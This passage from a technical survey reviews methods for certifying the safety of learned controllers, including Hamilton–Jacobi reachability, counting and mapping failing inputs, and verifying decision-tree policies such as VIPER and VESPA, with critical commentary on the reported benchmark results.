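*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certifies a much larger system, an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables. The method requires a *monotone* system, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Some traffic models are monotone because adding cars to one road never reduces the number on another later. The method also requires that raising a variable never turns an unsafe state into a safe one. Under these two conditions, the worst case in a box of states is the upper corner, where every variable is at its maximum,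 so the verifier can check that corner instead of the whole box. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of state variables.

A stabilizing controller can easily destroy monotonicity. The small example is monotone with u = −0.5x, because the next state is 0.5x. With u = −1.5x, the next state is −0.5x. This controller also halves the state's magnitude at each step, but the system is no longer monotone because the next state falls when x rises. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The tool immrax uses such an embedding for network controllers, but the sets it computes are again over-approximations, so false alarms can return.

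### Computing where failure becomes unavoidable

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* works backward from the failures, like the search that found the ACAS Xu collisions. It computes a value for every state instead of following individual sets. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) apply it to learned controllers in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*.

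Let l(x) measure how far state x is from failure, with zero or less meaning that the system has failed. The value V(x) is the lowest l that a run from x reaches before the horizon under the worst possible disturbances. (This V is not a Lyapunov function.) With k steps left, it follows the rule

Vₖ(x) = min( l(x), the lowest Vₖ₋₁ among the possible next states ),

and V₀ = l. A computer can apply this rule on a grid of states, one step at a time. In continuous time, the rule becomes a differential equation that gives the method its name. Failure is possible from every state with a value of zero or less.

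For the cruise controller from the earlier sections, l is the gap to the front car. If the gap p is at most 50 meters and the closing speed is w, the value function under full braking is V = p − w²/10 over a long enough horizon. At 50 meters, this formula matches the robustness scores of the separate runs described earlier, but it covers all closing speeds. A crash follows at 50 meters whenever the closing speed is about 22.4 m/s or more.

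The standard version of the method assumes the controller always takes the best action. It finds the states from which no controller can avoid failure, which is a good way to detect a rule that can't be satisfied. To check a particular network, Lin and colleagues fix the controller and treat errors in the perceived state as part of the disturbance. They use α,β-CROWN to bound the network's output around each grid point, and assume the controller takes the worst action within those bounds. This is sound but pessimistic, so a value below zero may be a false alarm.

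The method was tested on a rover with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units controls the rover as it drives toward an obstacle, and the rover's position estimate can be off by up to half a meter in each direction. The table shows the volume of states that the method and NNV each could not prove safe on this problem.

| Horizon | Hamilton–Jacobi | NNV | Ratio |
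| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

The ratio grows because of the wrapping effect. NNV replaced its set with a box after every step, as its documentation recommends, so part of the gap comes from that choice rather than from set propagation in general. The Hamilton–Jacobi computation took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.

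Lin and colleagues also compared their method with random simulation on the planning algorithm that a similar rover network had learned to imitate. They could enumerate this planner's actions, so its value function contained no error from network bounds. Even 10,000 random runs from each grid state missed many of the unsafe states that the method identified. For these states, the method also gives the sequence of perception errors that leads to the collision, and a developer can replay that sequence.

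In another test, an aircraft had to stay on the runway while a network estimated its position from camera images. The method proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds if the estimation errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of the errors in a test set.

The main limit is the size of the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per axis, three variables need a million grid points, four need 100 million, and the 12 variables of the quadrotor benchmark would need 10²⁴. The values between grid points are also approximate, so a careful user leaves a margin around the computed boundary. Lin and colleagues suggest learning the value function to handle more variables, but that function would need verification too, as a learned barrier does.

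## Measuring and mapping the failing inputs

A Hamilton–Jacobi grid shows where failures happen in the closed loop, but only for systems with a few state variables. Most other mapping methods check one decision at a time, which lets them handle controllers with more inputs. They either measure the size of the set of failing inputs or describe where it lies.

### Counting with a yes-or-no solver

An ordinary solver only determines whether a failing input exists. Marzari and colleagues showed in 2023 how to count failures with such a solver by asking two questions about each box of inputs:

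1. Does any input in the box break the rule? If not, the whole box is safe.
2. Does any input in the box follow the rule? If not, the whole box fails.

If both answers are yes, the algorithm cuts the box in half and checks each half the same way. When no mixed boxes remain, the failing boxes make up the whole failure region. Their share of the admissible set X is the violation rate.

Marzari and colleagues round the inputs to a grid so that the algorithm eventually finishes cutting up the input space. Their example is a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1. Rounding each input to two decimals gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations, and the algorithm counts 8,951 that fail, a violation rate of 87.7%.

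Exact counting is slow even for small networks. With two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, it took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

The problem is *#P-complete* (pronounced "sharp P complete"). The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many solutions there are instead of whether one exists, and the #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class. The proof again turns a 3-SAT list into a network. The clause "A or B or C" becomes

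y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up the results for all m clauses, so its output is m exactly when an assignment satisfies every clause. If the rule forbids an output of m, every satisfying assignment corresponds to one failing input, and every failing input to one satisfying assignment. Counting failures therefore also counts the solutions of 3-SAT, a problem already known to be #P-complete.

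The two counts match only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, as the proof assumes. With fractional inputs, a = b = 0.5 would also satisfy the clause, and the counts would differ.

### Estimating the count with coin flips

Marzari and colleagues also introduced CountingProVe, which estimates the violation rate by counting exactly in only a small part of X. One run works as follows:

1. Sample failing inputs from the current box and find their median along one input variable.
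2. Cut the box at the median, so that about half of the sampled failures lie on each side.
3. Flip a coin to decide which side to keep, and discard the other.
4. Repeat until the box is small enough for an exact count.
5. If the count is n after s cuts, estimate the total number of failures as 2^(s−β) · n, where β is a small positive number.

Each coin flip keeps a given failing input with probability ½, so the input remains after all s flips with probability 2^(−s). Multiplying by 2^s cancels this reduction on average, regardless of where the cuts are made. The average estimate is therefore 2^(−β) times the true number of failing inputs.

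By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. One run therefore overestimates the number of failures with probability at most 2^(−β). CountingProVe makes t runs and keeps the lowest estimate, which is too high only if all t runs overestimate. This happens with probability at most 2^(−βt).

Marzari and colleagues used β = 0.02 and t = 350. With this β, the result of a single run may be too high with a probability of up to 98.6%. With 350 runs, that probability is at most 2^(−7), or about 0.8%.

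Applying the same procedure to the inputs that follow the rule gives an upper bound on the violation rate, and this bound also has up to a 0.8% chance of being wrong. The guaranteed confidence for the whole interval is therefore about 98.4%, slightly below the 99% the paper states.

Bad cuts make the bounds looser but not less reliable. Suppose 1,000 inputs fail and a single cut puts 900 of them on one side. Ignoring β, each run then gives an estimate of either 1,800 or 200. The lowest estimate, 200, is a correct but not very useful lower bound.

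The choice of β and t also matters. The table shows three settings that give similar guarantees for a network whose true violation rate is 55.22%.

| β | Runs | Interval | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 5 | 19.39% to 84.35% | 32 seconds |
| 0.1 | 70 | 51.36% to 59.17% | 8 minutes |
| 0.02 | 350 | 54.13% to 57.50% | 34 minutes |

### What the intervals show for ACAS Xu

Marzari and colleagues applied CountingProVe to the ACAS Xu property φ₂, which concerns a distant, slow intruder. For network 2.7, the violation rate lies between 2.35% and 5.22%. Computing these bounds took four hours, whereas the verifier α,β-CROWN returned one failing input in about 8 seconds.

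According to the paper, the lower bound amounts to 23,547 failing inputs if each input variable is given to three decimals. That number fits a grid of 1,001 × 1,001 points, which covers only two variables. The network has five, so the count on a five-variable grid at the same resolution would be far higher. The percentages do not depend on this count.

Marzari and colleagues want counting to help developers choose between unsafe networks, but their ACAS Xu results are too imprecise for this. Across the 34 networks they list, the highest lower bound on the violation rate is 2.35% and the lowest upper bound is 2.50%. All the intervals therefore overlap, and the results do not show that any of these networks has a lower violation rate than another.

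Network 3.3, which is on the list, appears to be safe. CountingProVe puts its violation rate between 0% and 2.54%, but α,β-CROWN proved in 74 seconds that it never violates φ₂. It therefore makes sense to run an ordinary verifier first and count violations only if it finds one.

### Bounds without a chance of error

Splitting and bounding the input set, as in the earlier one-unit example, also bounds the violation rate. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) develops this into a general algorithm. Its bounds are certain and remain valid whenever the user stops the computation.

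The algorithm also works with non-uniform input distributions. It then adds up the probability of each box instead of its volume, so inputs that occur more often count for more. On a robustness problem with ACAS Xu networks, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

Where the algorithm cuts the input space greatly affects its running time. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* describes a method that samples inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs and trains a regression tree to place the cuts there. For one ACAS Xu network with normally distributed inputs, it bounded the probability of a safe output between 92.4% and 99.2% in about four minutes. A simpler version that always halves the longest side of a box did not finish within two hours.

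These figures are not comparable with the CountingProVe intervals, even though both papers describe the rule as ACAS Xu's second property. Here an output is unsafe if "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, whereas under φ₂ it is unsafe if "clear of conflict" has the highest.

Controllers with more inputs are still hard to measure. For rocket-landing controllers, which have nine inputs, the lower and upper bounds were between 8 and 65 percentage points apart, and a 65-point gap leaves the true value very uncertain.

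### Maps from the inside and the outside

A violation rate measures the size of the failure region but not its location. Researchers locate the region by computing a *preimage*, the set of all inputs in X that the network maps to a given set of outputs. The preimage of the unsafe outputs is the failure region.

The exact method, which Matoba and Fleuret published in 2020, goes through the network's linear pieces. Within each piece, the output for an input x is Tx + t, so a linear condition on the output becomes a linear condition on the input. The failing part of each piece is therefore a *polytope*, a bounded region with flat sides. The method is slow because there are many pieces.

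Faster methods enclose the network between linear functions, as in the proofs over many steps. For the one-unit controller f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.9) with x between 0 and 1, the bounds are

a(x − 0.9) ≤ f(x) ≤ 0.1x,

where a can be any number from 0 to 1. Outputs above 0.05 are unsafe, and the true failure region is x > 0.95.

The upper line gives an *outer map*. An input can fail only if 0.1x is above 0.05, so every failure has x > 0.5. The lower line gives an *inner map*, because an input certainly fails if a(x − 0.9) is above 0.05. With a = 0.8, this map covers all x above 0.9625. It covers exactly the true failure region when a = 1 and no inputs when a = 0.5.

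Cutting X into parts and computing new lines for each part tightens the outer map:

| Cuts so far | Outer map | Size relative to the true region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | x > 0.5 | 10 times |
| At 0.5 | x > 0.75 | 5 times |
| At 0.5 and 0.75 | x > 0.875 | 2.5 times |
| At 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 | x > 0.9375 | 1.25 times |

INVPROP (Kotha and colleagues, 2023) computes outer maps. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool that computes both inner and outer maps. The tool repeats the cycle of splitting and bounding, and searches for the slopes that make the inner map as large as possible or the outer map as small as possible. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) illustrates the cycle with a two-dimensional example.

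Zhang and colleagues measure a map by its *coverage*, which is its volume divided by the volume of the true preimage. Coverage is at most 100% for an inner map and at least 100% for an outer map. The true volume is unknown, so they estimate it from random samples. Coverage is therefore also an estimate, although the map itself comes with a proof.

On a small network that assigns positions to four parking lots, the exact method took 3,175 seconds on average. INVPROP produced outer maps about 6% larger than the true preimages in 0.8 seconds, and PREMAP produced ones about 8% larger in 1.1 seconds. INVPROP did slightly better on this task, but Zhang and colleagues explain that the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of layers, while PREMAP's grows linearly.

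### Boxes with a statistical guarantee

Another way to save time is to accept a small error. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) presents *ε-ProVe*, which divides X into boxes and uses random samples to judge whether each box is safe. It guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that only a small share of the points it labels safe are violations. It also guarantees that the boxes labeled safe cover most of the safe region, if that region is not too scattered.

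*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, a method designed to produce fewer, larger boxes. RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random inputs by whether the network's output has the property of interest, then trains many shallow decision trees on these labels. Each leaf of a tree covers a box, and RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every training input produces an output with the property.

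A box with few training inputs might pass by luck, so RF-ProVe draws n new inputs from it and discards the box if any of them lacks the property. As in random testing, a box in which the property holds for less than a share R passes with a probability below R^n. To keep this probability below δ, the method needs

n = ln δ / ln R.

With R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, the values in the experiments, n is 1,379.

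One weakness of the guarantee is that the 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. With 1,024 candidate boxes, the paper's example, about one bad box could pass on average in the worst case. Doubling the sample to about 2,760 inputs per box would give the same confidence for all 1,024 together.

Second, RF-ProVe skips the new samples if a box already contains n training inputs. The trees chose that box because those inputs had no exceptions, so the inputs are not an independent test of it.

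On LunarLander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land, the new samples reduced the share of the map that was wrongly included from 3.54% to 0.3%. They also reduced the number of boxes from 190 to 42.

### Comparing the maps

Marzari and colleagues compared these methods on four tasks, and the 2026 survey reprints most of the results. The tasks are vertical collision avoidance with the VCAS networks, CartPole, LunarLander, and Dubins rejoin, in which an aircraft has to join another in formation. The researchers set a coverage target of 90% for VCAS and Dubins rejoin and 75% for CartPole and LunarLander. "Error" is the share of the returned map that lies outside the true preimage.

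| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0 | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0 | 32.4 |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
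| LunarLander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0 | 85.4 |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

The exact method took about 500 times as long as PREMAP on VCAS, and PREMAP took about 40 times as long as RF-ProVe. The exact method took longer than PREMAP partly because the approximate methods only had to reach a 90% target.

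PREMAP missed the target on Dubins rejoin, but this may be only weak evidence against the method. Zhang and colleagues limited it to 1,000 iterations in their own experiments, and a similar limit probably stopped it here, since it ended with 1,002 pieces.

The benchmark maps the inputs for which a network prefers a particular action, although the survey describes these figures as coverage of the "unsafe preimage". For CartPole, the action is one of the two pushes, neither of which is unsafe in itself. The figures measure how well the methods can map a region of this kind, but not how large or complicated these controllers' failure regions are.

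A real failure map with 90% coverage would also miss many failures. If 5% of all inputs fail, the missed failures make up 0.5% of all inputs, or one in 200. An operator who wants to avoid every failure therefore needs an outer map.

### Turning one counterexample into a region

A counterexample can also be used to start an exact map. If a solver finds that the one-unit controller fails at x = 1, where the unit is active, the formula for an active unit gives the whole failure region, x > 0.95.

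In a larger network, fixing which units are active gives the failing part of one linear piece. The search then moves to the next piece with a counterexample, until none are left. Teuber and colleagues use this method in Mosaic, which first replaces a rule's nonlinear conditions with linear approximations. These approximations can create false counterexamples, but within a single piece the outputs are linear functions of the inputs, so an exact solver can check the original conditions without considering the rest of the network.

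Mosaic checked the VCAS networks, which have six hidden layers of 45 units. Each network handles one previous advisory and chooses among nine possible new advisories. The rule it checked came from VerSAILLE, so a network that passes avoids near-collisions for unlimited time. The check covered intruders in level flight, height differences of up to 8,000 feet, and encounters 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision. It ignored "clear of conflict" advisories.

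| Previous advisory | Verdict | Counterexample regions | Hours to the first | Hours in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not climb | Safe | – | – | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | – | – | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 0.04 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 0.08 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 | 0.97 | 4.05 |
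| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 | 0.36 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 | 1.39 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 | 0.53 | 4.45 |

Finding one counterexample took about 2 to 83 minutes, while mapping all the failing inputs took 3.7 to 5.5 hours. For the first unsafe network, the full map took more than 100 times as long as finding one counterexample.

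The total volume of the regions would be a better basis than their number for judging which network is the most dangerous. A region can be large or tiny, so 5,259 regions may cover more of the input set than 49,428.

The exact check was necessary for the "do not climb" network because the search reported only false counterexamples when it used the linear approximations alone. The two safe verdicts hold only for intruders flying level. Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both networks in a less thorough search with climbing or descending intruders.

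### Volume is not the probability of failure

Marzari and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the violation rate can also be used to estimate the probability of an unsafe action. This holds if every input in X is equally likely. In operation, however, a controller's actions affect which states it reaches next, as the 2026 survey also points out.

Suppose a machine's temperature x ranges from 0 to 1. At every step, the controller moves x halfway toward a target and decides whether to sound an alarm. The alarm must sound whenever x is above 0.95. Controller A has a target of 0.5 and never sounds the alarm. Controller B has a target of 0.97 and follows this rule except when x is between 0.96 and 0.98.

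| | Controller A | Controller B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failing inputs | Above 0.95 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Violation rate | 5% | 2% |
| Share of 100 decisions that fail, from a random start | 0.05% on average | At least 93% |

Controller A can fail only on its first decision, because the temperature is at most 0.75 after one step. Controller B enters its failure region within seven steps from any starting state and stays there. B has the lower violation rate, but in use it fails almost constantly.

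Some evidence suggests that small failure regions also matter in practice. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of controllers on a grid game and a robot-navigation task, then mapped the inputs at which a small disturbance leads to a bad decision. These inputs were sometimes concentrated in small regions that ordinary tests would probably miss, but a few of them had a major effect on safety.

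The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues can use a realistic distribution instead of volume, which helps, but someone has to supply that distribution. It can come from recorded runs, although these may contain few of the rare situations that matter most. The distribution also changes whenever the controller does, so developers need new recordings after retraining.

The problem is much smaller when the map shows start states instead of single decisions, because the controller does not affect where it starts. Standard CartPole draws its start states uniformly from a box, so the share of that box from which the pole falls is exactly the probability of failure, as long as the real starts follow the same distribution. But the preimage methods above map single decisions, so they can't compute this share without a model of the dynamics.

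### When a map has too many pieces

A map with 49,428 regions is complete but too large for a person to read in practice. At one minute per region, it would take more than 800 hours. According to the 2026 survey, exact methods often produce maps so fragmented that they are hard to interpret and exhaust the computer's memory.

The shape of the pieces is one reason a map can need so many of them. Suppose a controller has two inputs, x and y, between 0 and 1 and fails whenever x + y is above 1. A single polytope describes this triangle exactly. Boxes inside the triangle with sides parallel to the axes leave gaps along its diagonal edge, and n of them cover at most n/(n + 1) of its area, so covering 90% takes 9 boxes and covering 99% takes 99. A slightly lower coverage target can therefore make a map much easier to read.

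The number of polytopes needed also depends on the kind of map. On Dubins rejoin, Zhang and colleagues needed 677 polytopes for an inner map with 75% coverage, but only 43 for an outer map with 125% coverage. An inner map has to stay inside the true region, which takes many small pieces along the boundary.

The number of regions matters less when a computer uses the map, because it can quickly check whether an input lies in any of 49,428 regions, as long as they fit in memory. A person will learn more from the largest regions, or from those that contain states from recorded runs. Corsi and colleagues found that unsafe regions can move unpredictably during training, so a map of one version of a controller may be wrong for the next.

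## Verifying decision-tree policies

A decision tree has only one box of states per leaf, with the same action throughout the box, whereas a map of a network's failures can need thousands of pieces. Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019) point out in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers* that a tree usually has few enough regions to list in advance, but a network can have too many to store.

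Checking a single decision of a tree therefore requires little more than examining each leaf. Verification becomes difficult when the tree and the dynamics run together for many steps.

### One step of a proof

Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, verified a CartPole tree with three leaves:

- If the pole leans left by 0.014 radians or more, push left.
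- Otherwise, if the pole is rotating left at 0.201 radians per second or faster, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

In the standard task, all four state variables start between −0.05 and 0.05, where negative means left. A verifier splits this box of starting states at a pole angle of −0.014. Where the angle is below −0.014, the controller pushes left. In the other piece, the pole never rotates fast enough for the tree's second question to change the action, so the controller pushes right. The two pieces together contain exactly the original states, so the split adds no error.

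The error comes from the dynamics. One push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second. With interval arithmetic, the two boxes move as follows:

| Box | Angle | Angular velocity | Push | Next angle | Next angular velocity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.05 to −0.014 | −0.05 to 0.05 | left | −0.051 to −0.013 | 0.23 to 0.34 |
| B | −0.014 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 | right | −0.015 to 0.051 | −0.35 to −0.23 |

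At the second step, the controller pushes left in every state in box B, so the verifier doesn't need to split that box. Box A now extends 0.001 past the angle threshold. The verifier has to split box A at the threshold, because the controller pushes right beyond it and left in the rest of the box.

A state can only enter the sliver if its pole was already rotating right, so its new angular velocity is at least 0.29. The box doesn't preserve this link between angle and angular velocity, so the sliver also includes angular velocities from 0.23 to 0.29, which never occur there. The verifier has to follow these impossible states too, and because the policy pushes in the opposite direction in neighboring states, a tiny error can soon grow into a large one. Zonotopes would preserve the link, but cutting a zonotope at a threshold generally requires another approximation.

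### Why many steps are hard

Most boxes touch only a few leaves, so the number of boxes stays far below the worst case, in which every box touches every leaf. In that case, ten steps would produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 boxes for a tree with three leaves and about 10²¹ for a tree with 128 leaves. In Schilling and colleagues' experience, the size of the tree matters less than how often the reachable states fall on both sides of a threshold. This makes CartPole hard, because its controller keeps switching between left and right.

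Trees can even be at a disadvantage here, because a tree can push two neighboring states in opposite directions. A network that outputs a continuous force usually gives similar forces in similar states, which keeps a set of states together.

Schilling and colleagues also proved that the problem is hard even when each action just adds a fixed amount to the state. Their proof uses the tree and the dynamics to simulate a computer. The state variables store the contents of the computer's memory and the current position in memory. The tree compares these values with its thresholds to reach a leaf, and the leaf's action updates them for the next step. The system reaches its goal exactly when the simulated program accepts its input.

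This makes verification *PSPACE-complete* for a limited horizon, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Such problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. For an unlimited horizon, verification is undecidable, so no algorithm can give a correct answer in every case.

### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

Much of the work on verified tree controllers builds on VIPER, the 2018 method in which Bastani and colleagues train a tree to imitate a network. Each round has four steps:

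1. Run the current controller, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree after that, and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take.
3. Draw a training sample from all the labeled states so far, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. The weight of a state s is

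w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), taken over all actions a.

V(s) is the total future reward if the network acts from s onward. Q(s, a) is the total if the controller first takes action a and the network acts from then on. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action in s. When the CartPole pole is almost upright, either push still leads to a full score, so the weight is close to zero. If one push would make the pole fall with 400 steps remaining, the weight is about 400.

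The weighting lets a small tree get the most important decisions right. On the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while an earlier imitation method that weights all mistakes equally needed 7,967.

### A perfect player that could lose

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the Pong tree always wins, because they had no model of the game's dynamics. So they built a toy version in which a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle at the bottom must keep it from escaping. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests.

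The attempted proof uses the invariant that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen must return there within 40 steps. The ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to reach the bottom and come back. Because the motion is piecewise linear, the general-purpose solver Z3 could check all 40 steps without over-approximation.

Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. By examining this case, Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One was to add a question at the top of the tree so that the tree selects a safer action in the region where it had been choosing badly. The other was to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9 without changing the tree. With either repair, Z3 proved that the controller never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

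The CartPole proof was much weaker. The tree had to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that it does so for ten steps, or about a fifth of a second of motion. Bastani and colleagues also replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation and did not bound its error, so the proof applies only to the approximation.

They also tested whether a CartPole controller makes the pole settle upright. Neither the tree nor the network it imitated did, although both had perfect scores, which only require that the pole doesn't fall. A tree with a linear formula at each leaf, trained to imitate a conventional controller, passed. Using a more accurate polynomial approximation of the dynamics, they proved that this tree makes the pole settle from every state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero.

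### Proofs do not carry over to the network

A proof about a tree does not apply to the network it imitates. In toy Pong, the repaired tree is safe. The original network did not have the failure near the edge that the tree had before the repair, but Bastani and colleagues note that it may have had others, and they had no way to check.

Trees can also be safe when the network they imitate is unsafe. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, trained groups of trees to imitate two networks that steer a robot called Turtlebot. One network was unsafe because it could steer the robot into a wall, but the trees that imitated it turned the robot away at the last step. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence of training, since the training did not reward the trees for acting differently from the network.

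If a neural network is converted exactly into a decision tree, a proof about the tree also holds for the network. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes an algorithm that turns a ReLU network with a fixed list of actions into a tree that makes the same decision for every input. But a network's regions usually have slanted sides, so the equivalent tree has to compare weighted sums of variables with its thresholds. Its leaves are therefore not boxes, and it loses much of what makes ordinary trees easy to verify.

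### Covering the time between decisions

Z3 checked toy Pong only at discrete time steps, but a physical system can violate a safety requirement between steps. Schilling and colleagues presented the first method for verifying decision-tree controllers in continuous time. It uses a Taylor model to bound the system's motion between decisions. At each decision, it encloses the possible states in a box and, if necessary, splits the box at the tree's thresholds.

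A proof for the three-leaf CartPole tree shows that the pole stays within 0.06 radians of upright indefinitely. The proof follows the states for only 25 decisions, because by then the method was finding no new combinations of angle and angular velocity, so later steps could only repeat situations already covered. The proof does not cover the cart's position. The tree never uses the position, so the cart could still run off its track, which counts as a failure in the standard task.

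They also verified a quadrotor with six state variables, controlled by a 177-node tree that imitates a neural network. The paper gives the time to verify the whole set of starting states as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. Either is much faster than an earlier proof for the network, which split the same set into 16 parts that took 10 to 59 minutes each.

A harder version of CartPole, in which the pole starts out hanging down, was beyond the method in a first attempt.

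### High scores with missing proofs

VESPA, König and colleagues' method, checks the full CartPole rule, which covers both the pole and the cart. It cuts and moves boxes as in the three-leaf example. After each step, it deletes duplicates and any box that lies inside another box with the same action. It stops when a box contains a forbidden state and reports how many steps were safe.

Deleting these boxes loses no information, because the remaining boxes still cover every state. The verifier never merges boxes into larger ones, which would save memory but loosen the bounds.

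König and colleagues trained 21 CartPole trees with VIPER and 32 with a newer method that trains trees directly. They selected three of each kind that scored at least 490 out of 500 over 30 episodes. All six trees passed a ten-step check, the same number of steps as in the 2018 proof. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it proved one safe for only 27.

Random simulation found starts from which two of the six trees fail before step 200. One of these trees is the one described earlier that fails from only 12 of 100 million starts. For the other four, the proof may be missing because of loose bounds or a lack of memory.

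Simulation also found failures in 20 of the 21 VIPER trees. However, 18 of the 21 scored below 490, so an ordinary test would already have cast doubt on them.

### Training on the failed proof

When a proof fails, VESPA starts new training episodes from earlier states, where the controller might still avoid the failure, because in the violating states the pole has already fallen. To find these earlier states, VESPA records the actions that led to each box, then takes the violating part of the box and reverses the last ten actions.

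It then trains the existing tree for another 100,000 steps. Half of the episodes start in these earlier regions and half in the normal start states, so that the tree can still handle ordinary situations. Each region is equally likely to supply a start, whatever its size. In CartPole, an episode ends with a penalty of 100 points if the controller breaks the rule. The verifier checks the new tree, which replaces the old one only if its proof covers at least as many steps. The loop repeats up to 11 times.

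König and colleagues compared this loop with an otherwise identical one in which every episode begins from the normal start states. They also tested both loops on a version of MountainCar in which the controller sets the strength of the engine. The rule there is that the car must reach the top of the hill within 200 steps. VESPA traces failures back to the start and repeats the loop up to five times.

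| | Before | With counterexamples | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole, mean verified steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole, mean score | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| CartPole, runs in which the verifier ran out of memory | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| MountainCar, runs proved safe | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar, mean share of starts proved | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
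| MountainCar, mean score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, counterexamples sped up progress. The loop that used them reached an average of at least 85.1 verified steps after two rounds, while the loop without them took ten rounds to reach that level. After three rounds, the loop with counterexamples was ahead in 26 of 48 paired runs and behind in 5. The final averages are harder to compare because a run that runs out of memory contributes only the steps verified up to that point. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps.

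The paper pays too little attention to the fall in the score. CartPole gives one point for each step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so the lower score means that the retrained trees failed more often within 500 steps than the originals, even though their proofs covered more steps. The median score was still 492, so most of the loss came from a minority of runs.

König and colleagues suggest that the score fell because the new training episodes ended at step 200. But the comparison loop had the same limit and lost only 19 points, while the loop with counterexamples lost 73. The different starting points probably account for much of the difference. If the pole needs to stay up for 500 steps, a retrained tree is not necessarily safer than the original.

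This drawback did not appear on MountainCar, where most runs ended with a full proof. One reason is that the car always starts at rest, so the start states differ only in position. The verifier could divide the starting positions into 16,384 short intervals and check each one separately. Dividing all four of CartPole's variables as finely would produce about 7 × 10¹⁶ boxes.

The benefit of counterexamples is less certain on MountainCar. Both loops succeeded in 42 of the 60 pairs. Only the loop with counterexamples succeeded in 11, and only the loop without them succeeded in 4. If the two loops were equally good and the pairs independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur about one time in eight. The pairs aren't fully independent, because they come from only six trees.

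### Did training show that the counterexamples were real?

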